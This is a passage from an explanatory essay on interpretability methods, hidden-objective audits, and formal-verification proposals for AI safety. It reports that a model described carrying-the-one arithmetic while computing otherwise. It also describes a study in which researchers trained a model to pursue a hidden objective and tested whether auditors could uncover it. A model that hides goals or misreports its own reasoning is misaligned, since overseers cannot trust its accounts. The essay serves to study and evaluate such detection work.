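Checking an answer doesn't reveal how the model reached it. Researchers try to find out by looking for *features*, patterns of activity inside the network that correspond to something recognisable, such as the state of Texas. In one method, they train a second network to imitate a layer's output using only a few active features out of millions. They then name each feature by reading texts that activate it, trace which features influence one another, and change some of them to test whether the traced influences are right.

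In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found that features for Texas were active before the model answered "Austin", and that replacing them with features for California changed the answer to "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model used the state as an intermediate step for that prompt.

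They also examined how the model adds 36 and 59. One path estimated the sum while another computed its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described the school method of carrying the one. A model can therefore give a correct answer but an incorrect explanation of how it got there.

The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The second network doesn't reproduce the original exactly, and the graphs don't show why attention selects particular parts of the text. A feature's name is also a guess based on examples, so it could be wrong in the same way as a concept in a bottleneck model.

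Researchers have used features to investigate a model's behavior. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. This supports giving auditors more access, but it doesn't show how much the features contributed.

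Simpler tools sometimes do better than those based on features. A Google DeepMind team reported in March 2025 that detectors built from features were worse at recognising harmful requests than a weighted sum of the network's raw activity. Orgad and colleagues judge an insight by whether it improves somebody's decisions. By that standard, feature tracing has some successes but no general advantage over other methods.

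No one has used tracing to show that a large model lacks a dangerous aim. An auditor who finds no feature for deception may have overlooked it, labeled it as something else, or not tried the prompt that activates it. Such a result is more like a search that found no counterexamples than a proof.

### The "guaranteed safe AI" proposal

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose extending formal guarantees to AI systems that act in the world. A guarantee would need three components:

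- a **world model**, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings
- a **safety specification**, which defines the acceptable effects
- a **verifier**, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model

The guarantee may be a limit on the probability of harm instead of an absolute proof. It also needn't cover a large network's internal workings. For example, a language model could propose a plan for running a power grid, and a separate program could check the plan against the world model. If the check failed, the program could use a simple backup controller. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency put £59 million into a programme led by Dalrymple to develop this approach.

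The main objection to using formal verification for AI safety is that nobody can model the physical world well enough. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) argues that proofs are about symbols rather than the world itself, that the most serious threats involve systems too complex to model, such as human bodies and societies, and that nobody can measure the starting conditions accurately enough.

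Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can be cautious instead of exact. It can include every possibility that engineers can't rule out, and sensors can monitor for events that the model doesn't allow. How much this caution restricts a system depends on the task. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second and can slow by 8 metres per second every second. Ignoring reaction time, it needs v² / 2a = 400 / 16 = 25 metres to stop. If the model must allow for ice, on which the car might slow by only 1 metre per second every second, the distance is 200 metres. To be sure of stopping within 25 metres, the car would have to drive at about 7 metres per second, or 25 km/h, even on a dry road.

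Measuring the road's grip would let the car drive faster when that is safe, but the proof would then depend on the sensor. Engineers can test a sensor and bound its error, but they have no similar way to bound how a reader might use a chatbot's advice on chemistry. The reply is therefore reasonable for brakes and power grids, but weak for an assistant that answers questions on any subject.

Progress since 2024 has mostly been in software. In June 2026 Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, presented Signal Shot, a project to verify Signal's protocol and Rust code. The project's partners are Signal and Max Tegmark's Beneficial AI Foundation; Tegmark co-wrote the 2024 proposal. Five months later, Google DeepMind announced its own proof about Signal's compiled library. Clark Barrett, who also co-wrote the 2024 proposal, worked on CryptoProver and on the braking system that researchers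 verified with generated camera images.

Dickson also doubted that AI would improve such methods much before it was too late. AI has since made proofs about software far easier to produce, but this answers only part of the objection. Proofs about software can rely on a processor's manual to define what each instruction does, and there is no equivalent for how a pedestrian will move. Writing proofs faster also doesn't make generated camera images more realistic.
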